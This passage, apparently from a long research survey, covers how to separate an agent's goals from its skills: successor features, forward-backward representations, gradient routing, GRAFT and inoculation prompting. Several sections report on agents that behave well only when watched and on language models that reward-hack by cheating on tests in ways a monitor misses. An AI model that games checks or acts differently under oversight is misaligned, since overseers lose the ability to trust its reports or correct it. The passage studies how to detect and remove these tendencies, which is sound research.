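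The method predicted the direction of 87.7% of clear preferences, compared with 77.3% for a version that considered only the last stage of training. A version that ignored the order of the stages got 87.1%, so order matters less than the full list of goals. All three figures count reaching neither object as a possible outcome. When Brown and Young compared only the two objects, accuracy fell to 79.0%. They used one architecture and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent with only one random seed.

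The ten numbers that the method assigns to each agent summarise its behaviour. Brown and Young did not look for them among the network's 4.8 million weights, so their success does not show that the network holds its goals separately from its skills. Designers have achieved this separation in reinforcement learning by building it into the equations.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the value function into what the agent expects to happen and what that is worth. They write the reward for a step as

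r = φ·w.

Here φ lists features of the step, such as whether the agent reaches an apple and whether it reaches a coin, and w lists what each feature is worth. Barreto and colleagues compare w to the agent's taste, which may change. For example, an animal may prefer water when it is thirsty and food when it is hungry.

Let Q(s, a) be the value function for taking action a in situation s and then following some policy. With a discount factor of γ,

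Q(s, a) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

Because w is the same at every step, it can move outside the average. What remains, ψ, is the list of successor features, which counts how much of each feature the agent will encounter, with later encounters counting for less. (Barreto and colleagues leave the first step undiscounted. That multiplies all these numbers by the same factor and changes no choices.)

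Suppose γ is 0.9 and the first move determines the rest of the agent's path. Going left leads to the apple in two steps, so ψ is (0.9², 0) = (0.81, 0). Going right leads to the coin in one step, so ψ is (0, 0.9).

| First move | ψ (apple, coin) | Q when w = (1, −1) | Q when w = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Right | (0, 0.9) | −0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent that likes apples and dislikes coins goes left. Reversing these preferences makes it go right but leaves ψ unchanged. The agent passes the swap test, and the part that changed is just two numbers, which contain no skills.

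An observer can now also tell whether a value is low because the apple is far away or because it is worth less to the agent. A value of 0.59 factors into 0.59 × 1 for an apple worth 1 that is five steps away, and into 0.73 × 0.81 for an apple worth 0.81 that is three steps away.

An agent can learn ψ with any method that learns value functions, by treating each feature as a reward. Learning w is easier, because it only requires fitting the observed rewards to the features. Barreto and colleagues tested the idea in four simulated rooms with three kinds of objects. The objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps, for a total of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features collected more than twice as much reward per task as agents that reused whole policies from earlier tasks, which collected about twice as much as ordinary learners.

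### Mixed features and old habits

The split is less clean when the agent learns its own features. Multiplying ψ by any invertible matrix and w by the matching inverse leaves every value of Q unchanged. For example, replacing the two successor features with their sum and the coin feature changes ψ to (0.81, 0) for left and (0.9, 0.9) for right. The matching change to w is from (1, −1) to (1, −2), and the values are still 0.81 and −0.9.

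Now suppose a developer wants the agent to stop caring about coins and sets the second number in w to zero. In the original version, w becomes (1, 0) and the agent goes left to the apple. In the transformed version, w becomes (1, 0) too, but there it means that apples and coins are each worth 1, so the agent goes right to the closer coin. The transformation mixes tastes with each other but keeps them out of ψ, as long as the same ψ is used for every w. The results on recovering a group of factors have the same limit. The problem does not arise if the designer chooses the features.

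A more serious difficulty is that ψ predicts what will happen if the agent follows a particular policy, and that policy usually served some goal. Suppose an agent in a maze can either stay put or go up to a junction, with an apple one step to the left and a coin one step to the right. An agent trained to get apples turns left at the junction, so its ψ for going up is (0.81, 0). If a developer changes w to (−1, 1), going up scores −0.81 and staying put scores 0, so the agent stays put. Going up and then right would have been worth 0.81, but ψ, which was supposed to be neutral between goals, assumes that the agent will turn towards the apple.

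Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several old policies and choosing the action with the highest score under any of them. If one of those policies had sought coins, the agent would go up. They prove that the resulting loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × (the distance from the new w to the nearest old one),

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature list and the estimates of ψ are exact. This confirms that an agent should do well on tasks that resemble old ones, but it promises little when tastes reverse. From (1, −1) to (−1, 1), the distance is 2.83 and the bound is about 57, in a maze where no route is worth more than 1.

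### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need to choose features or store a list of old policies. Their method lets an agent explore without any reward and later turns whatever reward someone specifies into a task vector, z. It uses two networks. The backward network B gives each combination of situation and action a list of d numbers. The forward network F also gives a list of d numbers, but it receives the task vector as an input too. Training makes

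F(s, a, z)·B(s*, a*)

predict how much discounted time the agent will spend taking action a* in situation s*, if it starts with action a in situation s and then pursues task z. (The prediction is relative to how often that combination occurs in the training data.)

The vector z encodes the goal and is the average of r(s, a) × B(s, a) over the data. If only one place has a reward, z is B for that place, up to scale. To make the agent seek the apple and avoid the coin, one can set z to B(apple) − B(coin). The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

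If training is perfect, this rule is optimal for every reward. The value function of the agent's own policy is the sum of the predicted times, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Because z already contains the rewards, this sum equals F(s, a, z)·z. The agent therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own policy, and a policy with that property is optimal.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, write the training objective, which the networks minimise, as

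½ × average of [F(x, z)·B(y) − γF̄(x′, z)·B̄(y)]² − (1 − γ) × average of F(x, z)·B(x).

Here x is a situation and action from the data, x′ is the next situation with the action the agent would take there to pursue z, and y is another situation and action drawn at random. The bars mark older copies of the networks. The squared term trains the prediction from the present step to equal γ times the prediction from the next one. Predicting zero everywhere would satisfy that, so the last term raises the prediction for the agent's current situation and action.

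This objective includes z but no reward, so *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method only "pseudo reward-free". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual implementation, in which the task vector goes directly into the forward network. The skill part therefore receives the goal but doesn't have to store it. Receiving the goal as an input is how the method avoids old habits. At the junction, F predicts a left turn when z stands for the apple and a right turn when z stands for the coin.

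Rotating F, B and z together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the numbers in z have no fixed meaning. A task vector for collecting coins in one training run may mean something else in another. By contrast, preference weights of (−1, 1) on features chosen by the designer mean the same thing in every maze.

### What happened in simulation

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) reports that forward-backward agents reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on each task's reward, provided the exploration data were good. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that agents trained on a fixed set of recordings can make errors when they consider actions outside that data. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) reports that agents learn from less data when their uncertainty guides their exploration.

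Zheng and colleagues found that the usual proof that such training settles on an answer does not apply, because F and the agent's policy depend on each other. They tested the training in a world with only three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, the predictions still had clear errors. In a simple test of separation, F's output changed very slightly when every reward was doubled or had a constant added to it. The output should have stayed the same, since neither change affects what the agent should do.

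Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, trains F on the behaviour of whoever collected the data and does not give it z. It made almost no errors in the tiny world. It also improved average performance by 24% over ten groups of simulated robot tasks, but the results varied widely between groups. The score for a four-legged robot rose from 246 to 645, while the score for a two-legged walker fell from 400 to 379. On one group of tasks, moving a cube with a robot arm, the two methods scored 3 and 2, compared with 30 for the best competing method.

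Keeping the goal out of the skill part, however, can leave traces of earlier goals in it. The one-step version of F predicts what would happen if the agent took one action and then behaved like the data collector. If the data came from an apple-seeker, the agent at the bottom of the junction maze would again have no reason to go up for the coin. With these two versions, a designer has to either feed the goal into the skill part or accept those traces.

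### Rewards that do not fit in the vector

Zheng and colleagues prove that a task vector can represent every goal exactly only if it has at least as many numbers as there are combinations of situation and action. A grid with 40 open squares and four moves requires at least 160 numbers. If the task vector has only 50, at least 110 independent patterns of reward all produce a vector of zeros, so the agent can't distinguish them from having no goal. For some rewards, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large.

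Touati and Ollivier expect a short vector to lose fine detail first, because it mainly captures long-range movement. With a vector of 25 numbers, their maze agent often stopped right next to its goal. If an apple and a coin were on neighbouring squares, B might give them almost the same list of numbers, and the list for "apple but not coin" would be close to zero. Such an agent would not be neutral by Hubinger's measure, since it would achieve goals about regions better than goals about single squares.

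The problem may be smaller in practice than the theorem implies. Touati and Ollivier argue that navigating a two-dimensional grid does not require exact values for every possible reward, and that four numbers are enough. About 100 were enough to navigate in the video game Ms. Pacman from its screen images. If a designer knows that rewards will depend only on the agent's position, B can use position alone, but then z can't represent goals about anything else. Successor features are similarly restricted to rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features, although *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends some guarantees to other rewards.

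Some goals do not consist of rewards for individual steps, and may require an agent to choose at random. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example where the best policy picks evenly between its options. A standard forward-backward agent may fail to find this policy even with exact representations, because it takes the action with the highest score.

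### Predicting value and choosing actions

Many agents receive a goal directly, such as a picture of where a robot should put a cube, and compress it into a short representation. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) showed that this representation can contain everything needed to predict the value function and still lack information the agent needs to choose its actions.

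Their simplest example is an agent on a line of whole numbers, which can move one step left or right. The value of its position depends only on its distance from the goal, so a representation that records only this distance predicts the value perfectly. But if the goal is one step away, the representation is 1 whether the goal is on the left or the right, so the agent can't use it to choose a direction.

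Hyeon and colleagues call a representation Z action-sufficient if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0,

where A is the best action, G the goal and S the situation. Seeing the goal itself would then reveal nothing more about the best action. On the line, with the goal equally likely to be on either side, the distance representation falls short by 1 bit. Recording the direction closes the gap.

In a test on a four-by-four grid with two cubes, where every quantity could be calculated exactly, success depended much more on whether a representation preserved the information needed to choose actions than on whether it preserved value. Representations that kept only the direction of each target, and not its distance, tended to work.

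In larger simulations of a robot arm, one network proposed intermediate goals and another chose the movements, with a goal representation passing between them. Hyeon and colleagues trained this representation to predict either value or the arm's actions, and measured how often the robot succeeded.

| Task | Trained to predict value | Trained to predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
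| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Cubes seen through a camera | 5% | 53% |

The value-trained representation also did worse when the researchers supplied perfect intermediate goals, so bad planning does not explain the difference. With two cubes, however, a simpler method without intermediate goals did better than training on actions, succeeding 69% of the time.

Value prediction is a poor way to find out which goal an agent is pursuing, because it can erase the difference between goals that are equally far away. But action-sufficiency doesn't separate goals from skills either. A representation that contains only the best next move is action-sufficient, but computing that move requires all the route-finding. Hyeon and colleagues' encoder receives both the situation and the goal, so it could do some of the navigation.

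### Why the rewards have to vary

Successor features and forward-backward representations separate goals from skills because many different rewards can apply to the same environment. Predictions about where an action leads are useful for every reward, so the agent can learn them once. It has to store how much each outcome is worth separately, because that changes from task to task.

Training with only one reward removes this pressure. Suppose w had been (1, −1) throughout training and the agent had been free to learn its own features. It could have used the reward itself as its only feature, with ψ equal to 0.81 for left and −0.9 for right and a "taste" of 1. Every prediction would have been correct, but ψ would have contained the preference for apples over coins.

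Later training can undo the separation in the same way. Touati and Ollivier suggest that, if a forward-backward agent needs to do better on a particular reward, one can add a correction to its value function:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z + q(s, a).

The correction q starts at zero, learns only from that reward, and does not receive z. If the reward is for coins, q can learn to favour moves towards the coin. Later replacing z with the vector for apples would not remove that preference.

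The goal is also easy to find in these agents because the designer supplied it. The CoinRun agent had no preference or task vector to inspect. One could look for a w that fits its behaviour, but this is inverse reinforcement learning, where many different values of w can fit the same behaviour.

Even when the designer supplies the goal, the agent can pursue something else. Suppose a forward-backward agent explored only levels with the coin against the end wall. Its backward network could represent that place by the coin or by the wall, and the training objective would not favour either. A reward for coins might then produce a task vector that sends the agent to the wall even when the coin is elsewhere. If the agent also explored a few levels with the coin away from the wall, the objective would favour a backward network that distinguishes the two.

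## Can training choose where in a network a goal is learned?

Successor features separate an agent's preferences from its predictions because the designer writes the split into the equations. Most networks have no such split. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes creating one during training by choosing in advance which part of the network each kind of example can change.

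For the agent in the grid, training on walks to the apple might change only one region of the network, and training on walks to the coin only another. Deleting the apple region should then leave an agent that goes for coins. Most tests of the idea have routed topics, languages or cheating instead of goals, so they are evidence about values only by analogy. One early experiment did use two goals in a grid.

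### Masking the gradient

Gradient routing changes how training calculates gradients. The forward pass stays the same, so the network still computes its output from all its weights. When training then calculates the gradients, a mask at chosen points multiplies the gradient by a number, usually 1 or 0. Multiplying by 1 has no effect, but multiplying by 0 blocks the gradient, so the training example can't change the weights behind that point.

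Suppose a neuron's activity is a. The code replaces it with

m × a + (1 − m) × fixed(a),

where m is the mask and fixed(a) has the same value as a, except that training treats it as a constant. If a is 5, the result is 5 whether m is 1 or 0, so the network's output stays the same. But only the first term passes a gradient back, so setting m to 0 stops the example from changing whatever produced a.

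Cloud and colleagues first tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. An encoder compressed each picture into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilt the picture from them. For the digits 0 to 4, the mask let gradients through only the first 16 numbers, and for 5 to 9, only the other 16. A penalty on the size of the numbers pushed unneeded ones toward zero.

To check the split, the researchers trained new decoders that each received only half of the encoding. The decoder given the second half could rebuild the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training would not have given this result, because even an encoder trained on only one of the two sets of digits preserves enough information to rebuild the other.

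### The diamond and the ghost

In the grid experiment, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid with randomly placed DIAMOND and GHOST squares. The designers wanted it to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but in some episodes they could not tell which one it had reached. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when watched.

In ordinary training, the designers penalised the agent for reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarded it for every other arrival. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and go to nearby ghosts that were not under oversight.

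The agent trained with gradient routing had two sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that set how much each one influenced the next move. When an episode ended at a square under oversight, only the expert for that kind of square learned from it, and the gate learned to rely on that expert. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers steered the agent using only the diamond expert. The agent behaved usefully even with oversight at 1%, and at 5% it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight.

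The experiment separated two behaviours, but it did not separate a goal from a skill, because each expert received the whole grid as input and learned its own way to navigate it. Replacing the diamond expert with the ghost expert would change the agent's destination, but it would fail the swap test because it would also replace the agent's navigation.

A designer could try to get closer by giving the network a shared navigation part, which training can update in every episode, and two small goal parts, with each episode's label determining which one training can update. Practice at reaching either square would then improve the same navigation part. However, a mask only determines which weights can change, not what they learn, so the goal parts could still learn some route-finding. Preventing that would require another constraint, such as a limit on what the goal parts can pass on.

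### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose a hypothesis, which they call absorption, for why labelling one episode in a hundred was enough, even though the other 99 could teach either expert to go to the ghost. Under this hypothesis, the few labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region. Those features also respond to similar unlabelled examples and reduce the network's errors on them, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

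A region that has already learned more than the others can also learn a larger share of what remains. Suppose each region's contribution to a prediction is the product of two weights. Labelled examples have raised both weights to 0.5 in the chosen region, while both are still 0.1 in another region, so the contributions are 0.25 and 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a small training step on an unlabelled example raises the chosen region's contribution about 25 times as much as the other region's.

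Some of the evidence for absorption comes from a language model. Cloud and colleagues trained it so that learning to predict the word "California" could change only the weights that write to a single number in its internal state. That number also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction did not apply to those words. This suggests absorption, but words with related meanings tend to have similar representations anyway.

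Comparing gradient routing with a method called DEMix is more informative. DEMix also keeps a separate module for labelled data, but it switches that module off for all other data, so the module can't learn from unlabelled examples. In a test on children's stories, gradient routing removed an unwanted topic better than DEMix whenever some of the labels were missing. It also did better than filtering out the labelled stories, but the model performed somewhat worse on other stories.

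Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect more directly with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves a small part of each layer for the material that developers may want to delete, and divides the training data into three groups:

- Examples labelled as unwanted use the whole network but change only the reserved part.
- Examples that are clearly wanted run with the reserved part set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
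- Everything else gets ordinary training.

In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and then deleted the part reserved for Spanish. The labels had missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million leakage, and here it is about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish. Smaller models had higher leakage.

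Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. Using a model trained with correct labels, they calculated how much training on new, unlabelled Spanish examples would change each part of the network, relative to the size of that part's weights. The reserved part would have changed much more than the rest, as the hypothesis predicts. But Spanish and English examples would have changed the rest of the network by fairly similar amounts, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

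### What the separation costs

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Labels for whole articles inevitably miss some biology, because articles on medicine or chemistry contain it too. They compared their method with deleting only the biology articles before training, and with deleting the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well.

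The table gives each method's loss of performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 38% less computation. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one, because filtering left more of the training budget for other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
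| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the stricter filter did, but it slightly reduced general knowledge. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of further biology training after either masking or the stricter filter, compared with only 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in an already trained model.

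The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Anyone wanting to keep the full version for trusted users would have to loosen the masks. One looser setting reduced the penalty before the deletion to 30%, while the penalty afterwards was still 88%.

Labels can also mark wanted text as unwanted. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error in the bilingual test. Unless the labels caught every Spanish example, masking generally removed more Spanish than filtering did. It usually also made the model somewhat worse at English.

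The overhead of safety in these small models is far below tenfold, although a commenter on a LessWrong post about *Gradient Routing* doubted that such techniques could ever bring it below that level. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) later trained larger language models, with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each layer had a large shared core and a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity.

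Deleting a module left a model much like one that had never been trained on the subject, and the difference between the two on the removed subjects grew with scale. When some labels were missing, the method removed subjects far better than filtering did. The work is preliminary, and Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic, where two of them work, has not applied the method to its production models.

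In their design, virology text always changes the virology module but changes the core only with a chosen probability, 0.5 in their main experiment. A higher probability makes the complete model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the core after the deletion. The same tradeoff would apply to an agent with a shared navigation part. Walks to the coin would have to change the shared part for the agent to benefit from the practice, but each change could also make that part favour coins.

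### GRAFT

A tendency to cheat is closer to a value than knowledge of virology or Spanish is, because it concerns how a model uses its skills. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a method called GRAFT to try to confine such a tendency to a removable part of a language model.

GRAFT is designed for training with a flawed reward, where cheating earns as much reward as honest work. A monitor flags some kinds of cheating but consistently misses others. Penalising what the monitor flags can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. GRAFT never changes the reward, and uses the monitor only to decide where in the network the model learns from an attempt.

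The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer. One set, the retain adapter, is meant for wanted behaviour, and the other, the forget adapter, for cheating. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model attempts a batch of tasks with both adapters switched on.
2. Attempts that the monitor doesn't flag change both adapters.
3. Flagged attempts change only the forget adapter, with their gradient doubled.
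4. In a separate "anchor" environment, where cheating is impossible, the model works with only the retain adapter switched on, and only that adapter changes.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Leaving out a scaling factor, the update rule is

retain gradient = unflagged + 0 × flagged + anchor,

forget gradient = unflagged + 2 × flagged.

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. A flagged attempt changes only one adapter, while an unflagged attempt changes two, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones. Anchor training is included because the finished model must work without the forget adapter, and no other part of the procedure trains it to do so.

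The training algorithm also needed an adjustment. It normally scores each attempt as its reward minus the average reward for the same task. Suppose two flagged cheats and one honest solution each earn 1, and a failed attempt earns 0, for an average of 0.75. The honest solution scores 0.25 and the failure scores −0.75. The retain adapter learns only from these two attempts, so on balance it would learn to avoid what the model does. GRAFT instead subtracts the average of the unflagged attempts, 0.5, so the two scores become 0.5 and −0.5.

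### Results with Qwen3-8B

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, using a puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model also submitted the test for checking its answer, which gave it several ways to cheat, and the monitor detected only the most blatant.

The model cheated on most attempts without a countermeasure. Penalizing flagged cheating stopped the kind that the monitor caught, but the model still cheated in undetected ways on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that this model was honest.

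Before the deletion, the GRAFT model used the blatant cheat on up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, its rate of cheating of all kinds was 1.6%, down from 4.7% before training. When the researchers instead trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, cheating remained at about 22%, so the lower rate depended on the routing. The GRAFT model also got better at the puzzle. In a version where cheating was impossible, the main text reports that it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, while an appendix gives a gain of 19 points, from 60.2% to 79.2%.

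The forget adapter seems to have held a somewhat general tendency to cheat. With both adapters on, the model cheated on 39.6% of a set of programming problems it hadn't trained on, compared with 11.5% for the original model, and mostly by a method it could not have used in the puzzle. Deleting the forget adapter brought the rate down to 9.9%.

That tendency did not carry over to every new situation. Ward and colleagues also tried five versions of the instructions less like those used in training. In four of them, the model with both adapters cheated about as often as the original model. Deleting the forget adapter in those four lowered task performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, so the adapter meant for cheating had also learned something useful for honest work.

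### Willingness or ability?

In a larger experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate records of other models doing programming tasks, rather than rewarding its own attempts. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks whose grading had loopholes and instructed it to exploit them.

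When instructed to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT cheated on none of the 99 tasks. The original model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on roughly 30%, and a model trained with both adapters but no routing cheated on roughly 80%. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest records. Without the instruction to cheat, the results were less clear, because most of the methods resulted in cheating rates below about 5%. The researchers trained only one model per method, so chance may explain some of the differences.

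Ward and colleagues read the model's records and found that it never tried to cheat and always attempted an honest solution. This suggests that it had lost the willingness to cheat rather than the ability, since a model that had lost only the ability should sometimes try to cheat and fail. But a model that no longer noticed loopholes would also attempt an honest solution every time.

To help tell these apart, researchers could give the model a legitimate task that needs the same steps, or ask it to point out the cheating in somebody else's solution. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned, for instance, could still recognise harmful requests.

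The result also doesn't fit the idea that the tendency to cheat was stored in the forget adapter and removed with it. The original model was frozen during training, and it cheated on roughly 30% of tasks when told to. Deleting the forget adapter leaves that model plus the retain adapter, so the retain adapter must have suppressed cheating that the original model would have done. Perhaps it learned to counteract cheating because it was trained alongside an adapter that strongly promoted cheating. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring the instruction to cheat may not be desirable, because the model is disobeying its user.

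### Where GRAFT fails

Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT on a much smaller model in six simple environments, each with a monitor that missed some forms of cheating. GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method they tested, and the forms the monitors missed mostly disappeared along with the detected ones. However, the model often solved fewer tasks with GRAFT than with a reward penalty, and the experiments showed several ways GRAFT can fail.

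In one version of a sorting task, the model came to cheat on every attempt. The retain adapter then had no honest solutions to learn from, and GRAFT could not change that because it does not alter the reward. In an addition task, the researchers swapped which forms of cheating the monitor could detect, and the finished model cheated about 60% of the time. What the forget adapter had learned from the detected forms evidently did not cover the undetected ones.

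A third risk is that skills end up in the forget adapter and are lost when it is removed, because training on honest attempts changes both adapters. Without anchor training, performance on the real task fell to almost nothing in two of the six environments, although leaving out anchor training made no significant difference in the number puzzle.

The researchers offer three explanations for why undetected cheating stays out of the retain adapter:

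- **Less exploration:** a model that already gets the reward through detected cheating has little reason to try anything else.
- **Smaller updates:** if the forget adapter already makes an undetected cheat likely, the example has little left to teach.
- **Absorption:** the forget adapter takes a larger share of whatever update remains.

Cloud and colleagues' original account of absorption covered the last two effects. Less exploration is consistent with the result of the number puzzle, where the undetected kinds never became established. It can't explain the larger experiment, because the model there only imitated fixed records.

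The evidence for absorption in the narrower sense is weak, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. In exploratory tests, the gradients did not divide clearly between the adapters as they had for Shilov and colleagues. But one finding suggests that the form of the adapters matters. LoRA, a more common design that adds both adapters' changes to the same weight matrix, kept the behaviours apart less well. In the extreme case, where each adapter could make any change to that matrix, every unflagged example would change both adapters by the same amount, so neither could absorb more than the other.

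All of this relies on a monitor that recognises at least some cheating. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent attempt to do without one. The experimenter took pairs of cheating and honest solutions, computed the average difference between a model's representations of them, and used this difference as a steering vector to give two adapters opposite starting points. Deleting the adapter that started closer to cheating reduced cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%.

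The method needs no labels on the model's own attempts, but someone still has to supply the pairs. The vector was too imprecise to use for deciding which attempts to route. An earlier test had made it look better than it was because the cheating examples came from a different source than the honest ones. A vector for vampires against werewolves separated those examples just as well.

### Supplying the trait during training

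Several other methods use something outside the weights to induce an unwanted trait during training, so that the weights change less to produce it, and then remove that outside influence. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this with an instruction in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model, tested without that instruction, answered in English but still often used capitals. Training with an instruction to use capitals instead had the opposite effect.

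The probable reason is that a model learns little from outputs it already predicts. Suppose it gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.98 with it. For a simple choice between two languages, the training signal towards Spanish is proportional to 1 minus that probability, which the instruction reduces from 0.99 to 0.02. The instruction doesn't make the capitals easier to predict, so the model still learns them.

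Tan and colleagues found that an instruction works as an inoculation only if the model understands what it implies. When an instruction relied on an arbitrary fact about a named character, it worked only after they had taught the model that fact. Inoculation also limited emergent misalignment. Models trained on narrow bad behaviour with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" learned that behaviour but became much less misaligned in general than models trained without it.

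However, the trait does not disappear. Tan and colleagues still brought out broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code by telling them that they write insecure code, although training had included no such instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the prompt's wording can make a large difference. In one experiment, a model scored 90.6 out of 100 for writing in capitals when given the inoculation prompt, but 14.0 when other prompts asked for capitals.

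Inoculation prompting therefore seems to tie a trait to a kind of prompt rather than to a location in the network. This leaves developers with no specific part of the network to delete, and the model may behave well until it receives a prompt similar to the one used in training. Hubinger worried about a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, and inoculation prompting can accidentally produce a mild version of such a model.

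Preventative steering supplies a trait inside the network during training. It uses a persona vector, which is the average difference between a model's representations when it shows a character trait, such as flattery, and when it doesn't. The developer adds this vector to the model's internal state during training, pushing the model towards the trait, and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training examples show flattery at a strength of 5. If the vector supplies 5, the weights don't need to learn any flattery, and the model returns to its original level of flattery once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 7, the weights may learn −2 to compensate, and the finished model would flatter less than it did before training.

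In the number puzzle, Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating without eliminating it, and that both solved fewer puzzles than GRAFT. When cheating was possible on only half of the puzzles, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter, a set of extra weights. They trained this adapter to show only the unwanted trait, froze it, and left it attached while a second adapter learned the real task. Then they discarded the first adapter. This method resembles GRAFT, except that the first adapter finishes training before the second starts. Across nine experiments, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting or preventative steering but preserved less of the wanted ones, though the margins of error were wide.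 The basic version also left fewer prompts that unexpectedly brought the unwanted trait back.

An adapter can hold things, including skills, that no prompt would bring out. In one experiment, all the training answers were in French written in a cipher that the original model could not use. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because telling a model to use a cipher it doesn't know has no effect.

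These methods separate whatever the developer can demonstrate in isolation, whether it is a value or a capability. To isolate a goal, the developer would need examples that show the goal but no particular skill. Any skill that always appeared with the goal would go into the same adapter.

### A separate value module

A value can also have separate weights from the start. In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) freeze a language model's weights and attach an independent module. They call this design the Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT). The module reads the model's internal state at one layer and compresses it into 128 to 256 numbers. A small network called a discriminator then scores those numbers for safety.

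The gradient of that score gives the direction in which changing the numbers would raise the score the most. The module turns this direction into 5 to 10 artificial tokens and places them after the user's prompt, where the model attends to them as if they were text. The module updates these tokens as the model generates its answer.

Chen and colleagues train the module first to recognise harmful text in isolation, then to judge an answer in light of the prompt, and finally to produce tokens that lead the model to safe answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, the module cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 67.0% to 18.5%, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text and took 52% to 65% longer to generate answers. The test of harmful requests is better evidence than the large drops they also report in a harmfulness score, because that score comes from the discriminator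 that the module is designed to satisfy.

Removing the module restores the original model exactly, so everything the training added is in the module. But the module contains more than a value. To detect whether an answer is harmful, it has to recognise what the user is asking for and what the answer would help someone do. It gets much of this information from the model's internal state and learns the rest from labelled examples. The discriminator's score therefore resembles a value function more than a goal.

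The module also does not contain all the values in the system. The frozen model keeps whatever aims it had, including its disposition to follow instructions, and the module only steers its behavior. If the grid agent had learned to seek coins, a module of this kind might steer it away from them, but that goal would remain in the agent's own weights, and someone who inspected only the module would not find it.

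## Can values be kept apart from the concepts they are about?

Chen and colleagues' safety module judges an answer by reading the language model's internal state. Any value part similarly needs access to the capability part. An agent that wants people to be well needs concepts of a person and of being well, and it would need the same concepts if it wanted to make people suffer, so they belong with its capabilities. The value part can't hold the aim on its own because it has to refer to these concepts, and if they change, the aim may change too.

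### The pointers problem

John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where the values are a person's and an AI system is trying to serve them. He models the person as an agent that chooses the action with the highest

E[u(X) | action],

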